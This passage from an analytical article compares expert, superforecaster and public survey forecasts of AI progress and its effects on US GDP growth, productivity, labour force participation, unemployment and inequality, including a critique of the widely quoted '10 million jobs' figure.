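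LEAP's own earlier results count against timing as an explanation. In summer 2025, before the main survey began, its experts' average answers were already 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, close to their February 2026 medians of 20% and 24%. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the 2025 figures were shares of the vote, and a 20% chance of winning could represent a more optimistic view than a 23% share. Some panellists may also have repeated their old answers to a question that looked almost the same.

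The superforecasters' answers are the best evidence that timing mattered. Both surveys used superforecasters with similar forecasting records, so differences in recruitment should matter less than for other groups, yet their median for slow progress was 15 points lower in LEAP. Among economists, the extra AI specialists probably account for part of the gap. Comparing people who answered the main survey in October with those who answered in February would test the timing explanation more directly.

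### Different odds, similar economies

The two surveys differed much less in their economic forecasts than in their odds for each scenario. The table compares some of the median forecasts, including those for the rapid scenario. For economists and AI experts, the main survey's figure again comes first.

| | Economists | AI experts | Computer scientists (LEAP only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to 2030, unconditional | 2.5% / 2.5% | 2.5% / 2.5% | 3.0% |
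| Growth to 2030, rapid | 3.3% / 3.0% | 3.7% / 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Growth in the late 2040s, rapid | 3.5% / 4.0% | 5.3% / 6.0% | 5.5% |
| Participation rate in 2050, rapid | 55.0% / 55.0% | 54.0% / 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Wealth share of the richest 10% in 2050, rapid | 80.0% / 80.0% | 80.1% / 80.2% | 84.7% |

LEAP's economists gave rapid progress twice the odds that economists in the main survey did, yet both groups forecast 2.5% growth to 2030. The median economist in the main survey expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one, so moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid adds only about 0.13 percentage points to expected growth. Many people round their forecasts to the nearest half point, which would easily hide a change that small.

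The forecasts for the rapid scenario are conditional on rapid progress, so they didn't have to change. Their similarity suggests that the two sets of economists largely agree on what very capable AI would do to the economy, though they disagree about how likely such AI is by 2030.

The computer scientists thought rapid progress was relatively unlikely but expected it to have large economic effects. Their median chance of the rapid scenario was 15%, below the 20% that LEAP's economists gave. If it happened, the median computer scientist expected growth of 5% a year by 2030, compared with the economists' 3%. A quarter of them expected no more than 30% of adults to be in the labour force by 2050, less than half of today's rate. The group had only 51 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but these forecasts don't fit the idea that technologists forecast bigger economic changes simply because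 they expect AI to improve faster.

### Forecasts beyond 2030

The longest series of AI forecasts comes from Katja Grace and colleagues, who began surveying AI researchers in 2016. They ask when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest round, the answer moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The forecast wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

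The 2042 forecast comes from 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace's team thinks researchers at the top AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. The results were also more than 18 months old when they came out in September 2026.

These forecasts depend heavily on wording. When the researchers instead estimated the year machines could take over every *occupation*, their answer was 2098, 56 years later. An occupation seems to be just a set of tasks, and Portfolio reports that Grace's team can't fully explain the difference. Karger's scenarios avoid part of this problem by giving examples, but they depend on wording in other ways.

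LEAP's survey wave of April and May 2026 included a question about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

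Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though multiplying medians is only a rough guide. In February, the panel's median expert gave the same 20% chance to a "rapid" verdict for 2030, nine years earlier. The AGI definition is easier to meet than the full rapid scenario in that it does not require robots and allows higher costs, but it is stricter in that it covers every non-physical occupation. The most likely explanation for the matching forecasts is that respondents thought the rapid scenario could win the vote with much of its description unfulfilled. If so, they would probably give everything in that description well below a 20% chance of happening by 2030.

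In the same wave, forecasters predicted when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. In the slow scenario, AI can do only about half of eight-hour jobs. So by spring 2026 the typical superforecaster expected AI to surpass that scenario on software tasks well before 2030, even though superforecasters in the main survey had given it higher odds than any other group. They may have changed their minds over the winter, or their doubts may have been mostly about robots and the other parts of the scenarios.

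Panellists in this wave also forecast when the rapid scenario will arrive, but the institute's summary does not give their answers. In the next two waves, panellists used AI progress scenarios as starting points for forecasts about catastrophes, health and wealth. The institute describes these waves in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

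## Forecasts of growth and productivity

The median respondent in every group expects the US economy to grow by 2.4% or 2.5% a year to 2030. The groups also roughly agree on how much faster it would grow by then if AI progressed rapidly, but they differ more about the late 2040s.

### GDP growth by group and scenario

This table gives the median forecasts of annual GDP growth collected by Karger and colleagues. The first figure in each cell is for 2025 to 2029 and the second is for 2045 to 2049.

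| | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 2.5% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 2.6% / 2.8% | 3.3% / 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.0% | 2.3% / 2.6% | 3.0% / 4.0% | 3.7% / 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 2.5% | 2.2% / 2.2% | 2.6% / 2.6% | 3.7% / 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% / 3.0% | 2.0% / 2.2% | 2.7% / 3.0% | 3.5% / 4.5% |

The public's unconditional forecast for the late 2040s is 2.8% in the paper's main chart, which uses fewer people's answers.

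In every group, forecasts of growth to 2030 differ by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points between the slow and rapid scenarios. For the late 2040s, the difference is 1.5 points among economists and 2.7 among AI experts.

Timing partly explains why the rapid-scenario forecasts for 2030 may look low for a world in which AI beats every freelance programmer. The scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast covers the five years before 2030, when AI would still be less capable. If the economy grew by 2.2% in each of the first two years, it would have to grow by about 4% a year in the next three to average 3.3%. Timing can't explain the forecasts for the late 2040s, when such AI would have existed for about 15 years and the median economist still expects growth of only 3.5%.

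AI experts seem to think that slow progress would only delay AI's effect on growth. Assuming slow progress until 2030, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s is 2.6%, slightly above the economists' unconditional forecast, and a quarter of them expect at least 4.3%. The scenarios don't specify what happens to AI after 2030, so someone who expects powerful AI in 2035 can forecast fast growth in the 2040s under any of them.

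Respondents also gave low and high estimates (their 10th and 90th percentiles). For growth to 2030, the median economist's estimates are 1.0% and 4.0% unconditionally, and 1.2% and 5.5% in the rapid scenario. Rapid progress raises the high estimate by 1.5 percentage points but the low one by only 0.2. For the late 2040s, the range in the rapid scenario is wider, from 1.0% to 7.0% among economists and from 2.3% to 9.3% among AI experts.

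Some forecasts were much higher than the medians. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of AI experts gave a middle estimate of 10% or more for the late 2040s, and a quarter of economists gave 4.5% or more.

The paper's abstract gives experts' expected growth as around 4% a year by 2050, while a thread about the survey, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, gives 3.5% for the same scenario. Both are correct, because the median is 3.5% for economists alone and 4.0% for economists and AI experts together. The thread compares its figure with growth of "2.4% in 2025", but 2.4% is a five-year average.

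### Why the unconditional forecast looks ordinary

Economists give a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet their unconditional forecast for 2030 is almost the same as recent growth. Multiplying their median forecast for each scenario by the average probability they gave it shows how the two fit together:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5

Economists expect rapid progress to add 1.3 points to growth compared with slow progress, but only 0.18 points when weighted by its 14% probability. Moderate progress adds 0.6 points, or 0.28 when weighted by its 47.4% probability. Together, these put the weighted forecast a little under half a point above the slow scenario's 2.0%. For the weighted forecast to reach 5%, economists would have to expect growth of about 21% a year in the rapid scenario.

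Korinek and colleagues get an effect of similar size when their model assumes modest change, with AI adding less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. The comparison is loose because they measure the effect against an economy without AI, whereas Karger's slow scenario already includes useful AI assistants.

The same calculation works well for most groups, but not for AI experts:

| | To 2030: weighted sum | To 2030: stated | Late 2040s: weighted sum | Late 2040s: stated |
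|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2.8% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| General public | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 3.0% |

For the late 2040s, the AI experts' sum is 0.381 × 2.6 + 0.459 × 4.0 + 0.161 × 5.3, or about 3.7%, compared with their stated median of 3.0%. Medians don't have to add up the way averages do, but this gap is large.

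One reason applies to each person separately. An expert might see a 60% chance of 2.5% growth and a 40% chance of 8% growth. Her average is 4.7%, but her median is 2.5% because she thinks that outcome is more likely than not. The survey asked for medians, so 2.5% is the right answer, and it would still be right if she changed the 8% to 30%. Readers can therefore learn very little from unconditional medians about how large the effects of an unlikely scenario might be.

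Another reason has to do with combining people. Here are three invented experts who each give equal odds to two scenarios:

| | Growth if slow | Growth if rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Expert B | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Expert C | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Median | 3% | 5% | 3% |

All three are consistent. But the average of the two scenario medians is 4%, one percentage point above the median overall forecast, because the median forecaster changes from one column to the next.

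Chance may also play a part, because only 47 AI experts gave usable forecasts for this period. The 95% confidence interval for their unconditional median is 2.5% to 4.5%, which includes 3.7%.

A government planning its budget cares about average growth as well as the most typical outcome. The AI experts' 3.0% probably understates the average growth they expect. The weighted sum of 3.7% may be closer, but it also starts from medians and so gives too little weight to any chance of very fast growth.

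### Productivity

The team asked about **labour productivity** (output per hour worked) as well as total factor productivity (TFP). Labour productivity has recently grown by 1.9% a year in US businesses outside farming, and TFP by about 1.0%. In this table, the first figure is again for 2025 to 2029 and the second for 2045 to 2049.

| | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
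| **TFP** | | | | |
| Economists | 1.2% / 1.5% | 1.0% / 1.1% | 1.5% / 1.8% | 2.0% / 2.5% |
| AI experts | 1.2% / 1.7% | 1.0% / 1.2% | 1.3% / 1.9% | 1.9% / 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1.0% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 1.0% | 1.3% / 1.5% | 2.0% / 2.2% |
| General public | 1.0% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 1.0% | 1.3% / 1.6% | 2.0% / 2.5% |
| **Labour productivity** | | | | |
| Economists | 2.0% / 2.5% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 2.5% / 3.0% | 3.2% / 4.0% |
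| AI experts | 2.2% / 3.1% | 2.0% / 2.2% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 4.0% / 5.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% / 2.1% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 2.5% / 2.6% | 3.6% / 3.5% |
| General public | 2.0% / 2.2% | 1.6% / 1.9% | 2.2% / 2.6% | 3.0% / 4.0% |

Karger and colleagues compare the economists' TFP forecasts with the late 1990s, when computers and the internet arguably raised annual TFP growth by about 0.65 percentage points. They judge the increase in the economists' unconditional forecasts to be roughly half that size by 2030 and equal to it by 2050. This slightly overstates the forecasts, which imply increases of about 0.2 points by 2030 and 0.5 by the late 2040s, or about a third and four-fifths of the late-1990s increase. In the rapid scenario, the increases are 1.0 and 1.5 points, both well above the late-1990s figure.

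In the rapid scenario, economists and AI experts both forecast TFP growth of 2.5% for the late 2040s, even though their GDP growth forecasts are almost two percentage points apart. The faster GDP growth that AI experts expect would then have to come from more investment or more hours of work. They forecast labour productivity growth one percentage point higher than economists do, which suggests that they expect a much larger build-up of equipment per worker. AI experts may also have been unfamiliar with TFP and kept their forecasts close to the historical chart on the survey page.

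The economists' answers fit a standard rule from growth theory. When businesses invest enough for their capital to keep pace with output, labour productivity grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by workers' share of income. Textbooks often put that share at 60%. With TFP growth of 1.5%, 1.8% and 2.5%, the rule gives labour productivity growth of 2.5%, 3.0% and 4.2%. The economists' median forecasts for the late 2040s are 2.5% unconditionally, 3.0% in the moderate scenario and 4.0% in the rapid one.

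However, the match in the rapid scenario depends on an assumption about workers' share of income that the economists reject. They expect that share to fall to 45% in this scenario, in which case the rule gives about 5.6%. So either they expect less investment than the rule assumes, or they didn't take one forecast into account when making the other.

The economists' productivity forecasts also help explain why they don't expect faster GDP growth. Recently, GDP has grown about half a point faster per year than labour productivity. In their forecasts for the rapid scenario in the late 2040s, GDP grows half a point slower, at 3.5% against 4.0%. Labour productivity growth roughly doubles, but total hours worked shift from rising to falling, which cancels about half of the gain. This calculation is rough because the two measures cover slightly different parts of the economy.

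### Official projections, history and explosive growth

Karger's team collected nine official and private projections of growth to 2030. Only the White House budget office's projection, at 2.8%, is higher than the economists' 2.5%. That office normally assumes that the president's policies will take effect.

The gap is larger in the long run. The two projections that extend to the late 2040s put growth at 1.3% and 1.6% a year, while the economists forecast 2.5%. The abstract on the Chicago Fed's page gives the typical long-run projection as 1.7%, which is higher than both.

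Most official forecasters expect growth of about 2.0% a year to 2030, the same as the economists expect if AI progress is slow. The economists may be more optimistic than the official forecasters up to 2030 only because they take AI more seriously. That can't fully explain the difference afterwards, because even in the slow scenario, the economists' forecast for the late 2040s is 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points above the two long-run projections.

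The surveyed economists forecast TFP growth of 1.1% in that scenario, the same as the Congressional Budget Office's figure for the late 2040s, so the remaining difference probably comes from hours worked or investment rather than technology. Official forecasters explicitly build slow population growth into their projections. The surveyed economists may have allowed less for it, especially since the survey showed them a chart of past growth.

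The comparison is also slightly uneven, because some of the projections are for potential GDP and the team had to fill in some missing years. Potential GDP is what the economy could produce if it used its workers and equipment fully. These issues could explain a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point, but are unlikely to explain half a point.

In the rapid scenario, growth would be high by recent standards but not unprecedented. Karger and colleagues note in their general summary that the last ten-year period of US growth above 3.5% was 1992 to 2001. From 1951 to 1973 the economy grew by 4.06% a year. The population was growing faster then, so income per person could rise faster in the rapid scenario than it did during the post-war boom. Efficiency, measured by TFP, would also improve faster, with economists forecasting growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with around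 2% in the post-war period.

Some writers expect far more. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or higher by the end of the decade. At 30% a year, an economy doubles in less than three years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts the views of two economists. Anton Korinek has described scenarios in which GDP grows by 18% a year, while Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% in total over ten years.

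Acemoglu's figure works out at about 0.07 percentage points a year. The surveyed economists are more optimistic. Compared with their forecast for the slow scenario, they expect annual TFP growth to 2030 to be 0.2 points higher unconditionally and 0.5 points higher in the moderate scenario. But their forecasts are much closer to Acemoglu's than to the 18% or 30% scenarios. No group's median forecast is close to 30%, even in the rapid scenario.

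### What an extra point of growth does by 2050

An extra percentage point of annual growth makes a large difference over decades. An economy that grows by 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, and one that grows by 3.5% doubles in 20.

Karger and colleagues use the economists' forecasts to calculate the size of the US economy in 2050. They start from a GDP of about $23.6 trillion at the beginning of 2025, in 2017 prices. With 2.5% annual growth, GDP reaches $43.7 trillion. For the rapid scenario, they assume 3.3% growth until 2030, rising gradually to 3.5% by 2045 and staying there. GDP then reaches $54.7 trillion, which is 25% more. It passes $43.7 trillion in about 2043, roughly six and a half years earlier than with 2.5% growth.

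The general summary attributes the $54.7 trillion to 3.5% growth, but a steady 3.5% from the start would give nearly $56 trillion.

The 25% understates the difference AI makes, because the unconditional forecast already includes a good chance of moderate or rapid progress. The slow scenario is a better baseline. With its growth of 2.0% a year, the economy would reach about $39 trillion, and the rapid scenario's total is 41% larger. The AI experts' forecasts for the rapid scenario, compounded the same way, give about $71 trillion.

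These totals are very uncertain. GDP in 2050 would be about $31 trillion if growth followed the economists' low estimates for the rapid scenario and about $107 trillion if it followed their high ones. Growth is unlikely to stay at either extreme for 25 years, so the realistic range is narrower, but it easily includes both $43.7 trillion and $54.7 trillion.

### Klement's reading of the results

In a June 2026 commentary in Klement on Investing, Joachim Klement wrote that, according to these forecasts, slow AI progress would bring no acceleration and moderate progress would add only 0.1 to 0.2 points to GDP and productivity growth over five years. Even in the rapid scenario, he wrote, only industry insiders expected growth above 4%. He attributed the AI experts' greater optimism partly to "talking your own book", an investor's phrase for praising what one has money in.

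Klement is right about slow progress. In that scenario every group expects growth to 2030 slightly below the recent 2.4%.

Whether he is right about moderate progress depends on the comparison. This table shows how far each group's moderate forecast for 2030 lies above three possible baselines, in percentage points:

| | Above the unconditional forecast | Above the slow scenario | Above recent growth |
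|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| AI experts | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| General public | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Klement's figure of 0.1 to 0.2 points is correct for economists and superforecasters if the baseline is the unconditional forecast or recent growth. But the unconditional forecast already includes a nearly even chance of the moderate scenario, so subtracting it removes much of the effect he wants to measure. Moderate progress adds 0.4 to 0.7 points compared with slow progress, which is several times his figure. This comparison still excludes whatever AI contributes in the slow scenario.

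His productivity numbers are further off. The economists' moderate forecast of TFP growth is 0.3 percentage points above their unconditional one and 0.5 above the slow scenario. He may have misread the charts, which give numbers only for the unconditional and rapid forecasts. The economists' unconditional forecasts are above recent growth by 0.1 points for GDP and 0.2 for TFP, which is exactly the range he gives for moderate progress.

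Some Federal Reserve officials had argued that AI's productivity gains would justify lower interest rates, and Klement replied that gains this small would not. The unconditional forecasts support him because they already include the chance of fast progress, but they don't show that moderate progress would have a negligible effect.

No group's median growth forecast for 2030 exceeds 4%, but many people in every group forecast higher growth. In the rapid scenario, 23% of economists, 29% of superforecasters and 36% of AI experts expect growth of at least 5% a year to 2030. For the late 2040s, the median forecast in that scenario is 4.5% among the public and 4.0% among superforecasters. Nearly half of the AI experts are policy researchers rather than company staff.

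It is harder to test whether AI experts' forecasts are biased by their financial interests. Employees of AI companies often own shares whose value depends on high expectations, and the experts' GDP forecasts for the late 2040s are the highest of any group. But self-interest doesn't explain the rest of their answers very well. Their unconditional forecast for 2030 is the same as the economists', and their TFP forecasts for the rapid scenario are no higher. In that scenario they also expect more unemployment and lower household incomes than economists do, which would be unlikely to help promote AI. Members of the public are also more optimistic about growth than economists, though most have no particular stake in AI companies.

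Todd found that AI experts, like most forecasters, had underestimated how fast AI's capabilities would improve, so their record on earlier forecasts doesn't suggest a habit of exaggeration either. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His results concern only what AI can do, and someone can be right about that and still overestimate how much it will raise GDP.

People who expect AI to transform the economy are more likely to take jobs in AI, so their optimism could be the reason for their job rather than a result of it. Comparing company staff with policy researchers would help separate the two explanations, but both groups are so small that only a very large difference would show up.

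## Forecasts of work, income and wealth

All the groups expect a smaller share of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 than today, and a smaller share still if AI progresses rapidly. They expect unemployment to rise only slightly and the typical household's income to grow, but they also expect the gap between the richest tenth and everyone else to widen.

### Participation in the labour force

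The participation rate was 62.6% in January 2025. These are the median forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, with the figure for the beginning of 2030 first and the figure for 2050 second:

| | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% / 58.3% | 61.5% / 59.2% | 60.7% / 57.0% | 59.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.3% / 59.7% | 62.0% / 59.7% | 61.1% / 59.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
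| Superforecasters | 62.0% / 58.2% | 62.1% / 59.1% | 61.0% / 58.0% | 59.0% / 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% / 60.0% | 62.0% / 60.0% | 61.7% / 60.0% | 60.2% / 58.0% |

The paper's main chart, which uses fewer people's answers, puts the public's last figure at 57.7%.

A participation rate of 59.3% in 2030 would be low by recent standards. The monthly rate has not been below 60% since the 1970s, and the annual rate has not been that low since the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. The economists' 2030 forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios differ by 2.2 percentage points. Participation fell by 3.2 points in the first two months of the Covid pandemic, but most of the people who left the labor force later returned.

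The economists' unconditional forecast for 2030 is much less dramatic. They expect the rate to fall by 1.6 percentage points, or about 2.6% of its current level. Futurism incorrectly reported this as a decrease of "1.6 percent". By February 2026, as the survey closed, the rate had already dropped to 62.0%, completing more than a third of the forecast fall.

Economists expect labour force participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progresses slowly. Karger's team attributes this to demographics and other trends unrelated to AI. But the Congressional Budget Office, which also accounts for an ageing population, projects a rate of 62.1% for 2046 to 2050, close to today's. The economists may have extended the downward trend on the chart in the survey. They may also expect AI to displace workers by 2050 even if it improves slowly before 2030, since the scenarios don't specify how it progresses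 after that.

### Why unemployment barely moves

The unemployment rate was 4.0% at the beginning of 2025. The median forecasts, again for 2030 and then 2050, were:

| | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 5.0% / 5.0% | 5.0% / 5.0% | 5.0% / 6.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% |
| AI experts | 4.8% / 5.0% | 4.6% / 5.0% | 5.0% / 5.2% | 7.0% / 8.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.6% / 5.0% | 4.5% / 5.0% | 5.0% / 5.0% | 6.0% / 5.7% |
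| General public | 4.3% / 4.8% | 4.2% / 4.7% | 4.5% / 5.0% | 5.4% / 6.0% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists' forecast of 6% unemployment is below the rates of over 7% that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Unemployment could stay at 6% even if AI outperformed people at most tasks, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. A bookkeeper who loses her job to AI at 58 and stops searching after a year counts as unemployed only for that year, but she lowers the participation rate from then on.

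Multiplying the economists' medians for the two rates gives a rough picture of what all adults would be doing:

| Share of adults | January 2025 | 2050, slow | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 60.1% | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| Unemployed | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Outside the labour force | 37.4% | 40.8% | 45.0% |

The employed share falls by more than eight percentage points in the rapid scenario, and almost all of the people no longer employed end up outside the labour force.

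The gap between economists' forecasts of labour force participation under slow and rapid AI progress widens slowly, by 2.0 percentage points between 2030 and 2050. In today's population, that is about 270,000 people a year, or 0.16% of the labour force. Even if each of them looked for work for a year before giving up, they would raise the unemployment rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

More than half of the gap already appears in the forecasts for 2030, when AI of this kind would only just have arrived. That is surprisingly fast, since the economists otherwise expect businesses to take decades to adopt new technology.

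Some respondents think unemployment could reach the 10–20% that Dario Amodei warned of. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's high estimate for 2030 is 9.9%, so a typical economist sees roughly a 10% chance that unemployment reaches 10%. The AI experts' high estimate is 10.8% for 2030 and 15.0% for 2050, and a quarter of them gave a middle forecast of at least 13.5% for 2050.

Forecasts for young workers follow a similar pattern. Unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 was 7.9% at the beginning of 2025. In the rapid scenario, economists expect it to be 11.0% in 2030 and 10.0% in 2050, while AI experts expect 14.0% in 2030 and 11.4% in 2050.

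### Where the 10 million figure comes from

In their abstract, Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labor force participation under the rapid scenario to AI, "equivalent to around 10 million lost jobs". The 10 million figure is probably the most quoted number in the study.

A footnote in the paper gives the calculation, which uses only the economists' forecasts. From the 62.0% of February 2026, participation falls by 7.0 points to 55.0% in the rapid scenario, and by 2.8 points to 59.2% in the slow one. Karger's team assumes that AI displaces few people in the slow scenario, so it attributes the remaining 4.2 points to AI. About 270 million people belong to the population that the rate covers:

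(59.2% − 55.0%) × 270 million = 11.3 million

The team rounds the 11.3 million down to 10 million because the inputs are imprecise. The footnote also gives AI's share of the fall as 4.2 ÷ 7.0, or 60%, which is more than the "roughly half" in the abstract. Starting from the January 2025 rate of 62.6% would lower that share to 55% without changing the 11.3 million.

The calculation counts people outside the labour force, so it is imprecise to call the result lost jobs. Some of these people would have left by choice. One economist wrote that AI might make people so wealthy that they prefer leisure. The calculation also leaves out people who have no job but are still looking for one. By the rough employment shares above, 51.7% of adults would have a job in the rapid scenario and 56.2% in the slow one. The difference is 4.5 percentage points, or about 12 million people, so 10 million is slightly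 low as a count of jobs.

"Lost" is also misleading because the figure is the difference between two imagined versions of 2050, and the labour force might not shrink at all. If the adult population grew by 13% by then, a participation rate of 55% would give a labour force as large as today's. Karger's team uses the current population and calls its estimate conservative because a larger population would widen the gap.

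The same calculation for the other groups gives quite different answers:

| | Gap between slow and rapid in 2050 | People, at today's population |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 4.2 points | 11 million |
| AI experts | 5.7 points | 15 million |
| Superforecasters | 4.5 points | 12 million |
| General public | 2.0 points | 5 million |

The economists' figure also depends on reweighting, which lowered their forecast for the rapid scenario from 58.0% to 55.0%. Reweighting changed the forecasts for the other scenarios too, so the full three points can't be subtracted from the gap. The gap between the unconditional and rapid forecasts is a fairer guide. It is 3.3 points with the weights and 2.0 points, or about 40% smaller, if every economist counts equally.

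Sampling error is an even larger problem. The 95% confidence interval for the 55.0% runs from 50% to 59%. If the slow forecast is held at 59.2%, the number of people ranges from about half a million to 25 million.

The figure of 10 million may be a reasonable guess, but it describes a scenario to which economists give a 14% chance. Their slow-scenario and unconditional forecasts for 2050 differ by 0.9 percentage points, or 2.4 million people. That difference better reflects the effect they expect AI to have beyond its effect in the slow scenario.

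Descriptions of the figure changed slightly as it spread. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* described it more accurately than the abstract does, because the calculation counts people leaving the workforce. The thread quoted by Marginal Revolution gave a participation rate of 55% and then, in brackets, "roughly 10 million fewer jobs". Readers could easily take 10 million as the size of the whole fall to 55%, but that fall would be about 19 million people at today's population.

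### The chance of a much larger fall

In the rapid scenario, the median economist's low and high estimates for labour force participation in 2050 are 45.5% and 61.0%. At the low estimate, about 45 million fewer people would be working or looking for work than at today's rate, a change without precedent in the United States.

When Karger's team fitted a curve to each economist's estimates and averaged the curves, the result gave about a 14% to 15% chance of a labour force participation rate below 45%. The paper also gives a 10% chance of a rate below 44.8%, which doesn't quite fit, since a smooth curve could hardly put so much probability between 44.8% and 45%. On both figures, economists see at least a one in ten chance that more than half of adults would be outside the labour force.

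Some people's middle forecasts were already that low. A quarter of AI experts gave 44.1% or less. The superforecasters' median of 54.6% was close to the economists', but a quarter of superforecasters gave 35.9% or less, meaning they expect most adults not to be working.

These tend to be the people who expect the fastest growth. Karger's team split each group by whether a person expected growth of at least 5% a year to 2030 in the rapid scenario. The table gives each side's median forecast for participation in 2050 in that scenario, with the number of people in brackets:

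| | Growth of at least 5% | Growth below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 46.6% (15) | 58.0% (44) |
| AI experts | 50.0% (16) | 57.9% (29) |
| Superforecasters | 30.0% (10) | 59.0% (22) |
| General public | 52.3% (59) | 60.0% (157) |

The numbers on the left are imprecise because the groups are small, but the direction is the same everywhere. Most people who think very capable AI would transform growth expect it to do so by replacing workers. The rest expect both growth and labor force participation to stay fairly close to recent US levels, so a participation forecast of 55% doesn't describe either view very well.

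### Which jobs grow and shrink

The survey also asked how the labour force would divide among three groups, which it called occupations but defined by industry. "Business and analytical" covers information, finance and professional services. "Skilled trade and industrial" covers mining, construction and manufacturing. "Care and service" covers private health care and education along with shops, restaurants, transport and utilities. An accountant at a carmaker therefore counts as industrial, and a lorry driver at a haulage firm counts as care and service.

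The table gives median forecasts for 2050, unconditional first and rapid second:

| Share of the labour force | Business and analytical | Skilled trade and industrial | Care and service |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Actual, January 2025* | *20.4%* | *12.7%* | *46.3%* |
| Economists | 22.0% / 20.0% | 11.0% / 8.0% | 52.5% / 57.1% |
| AI experts | 21.0% / 18.0% | 12.5% / 9.0% | 50.7% / 49.8% |
| Superforecasters | 22.0% / 16.0% | 11.8% / 9.1% | 51.0% / 52.0% |
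| General public | 22.0% / 22.0% | 12.0% / 9.5% | 47.5% / 42.0% |

Economists expect the share of business and analytical workers to barely change in the rapid scenario, even though AI outperforms every bookkeeper, paralegal and freelance programmer in that scenario. They expect a much steeper fall in industrial work, perhaps because the scenario includes very capable factory robots. Because the labour force would also shrink relative to the population, industrial workers would fall from about 8% of all adults to 4.4%. Care and service workers would rise from 29% to 31%.

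The economists' shares aren't quite consistent. Their forecasts for unemployment (6%) and the three kinds of work leave 9% of the labour force for everyone else, mostly government and farm workers, a group that makes up 17% today. The economists weren't asked whether public employment would halve, and they probably didn't mean to forecast it.

Each respondent ranked ten occupations, drawn at random from a standard list of 43, by expected employment growth from 2025 to 2030, and marked where growth turned into decline. Health professionals, carers, personal service workers such as hairdressers, and soldiers ranked near the top. Clerks, machine operators and assembly workers ranked at the bottom, and most economists expected job losses in most blue-collar occupations. Assuming rapid AI progress slightly lowered the forecasts for most occupations but hardly changed their order.

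Karger's team compared these rankings with a measure of **AI exposure** that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. The measure estimates how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help someone finish in half the time, counting tasks that would need extra software as half. The correlation between exposure and the rankings was close to zero. If economists thought exposure led to job losses, they would have expected the most exposed occupations to shrink. Exposure also had almost no relation to how much the rapid scenario changed people's answers, with a correlation of about −0.10.

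One explanation is that exposure to AI can either reduce or increase demand for workers. If AI halves the time their work takes, a clerk may become redundant while an engineer may find more customers. Robots and foreign competition also threaten assembly workers much more than language models do. But only about 16 economists ranked each occupation, so chance could also hide a moderate relationship. The result therefore doesn't show that exposure measures are useless for predicting job losses.

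Forecasters expect people who keep their jobs to use AI more. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study estimated that generative AI assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of US work hours in late 2024. Economists expect that share to reach 10% by 2030 and 40% by 2050, or 24% and 62% in the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms every freelance programmer. Superforecasters expect a lower share in the rapid scenario, 33% in 2050.

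### Wealth, pay and household income

The survey used three measures of who gains. The first is the share of household wealth that the richest 10% of households own, which was 71.2% in 2023. The second is **labour's share of output**, the part of what businesses produce that goes to workers as pay and benefits, which was 55.5% in 2025. The third is the income of the household in the middle of the distribution, which was $80,610 in 2023. The table gives the median forecasts for 2050, unconditional first and rapid second, with income in 2023 dollars:

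| | Wealth of the richest 10% | Labour's share of output | Median household income |
|---|---|---|---|
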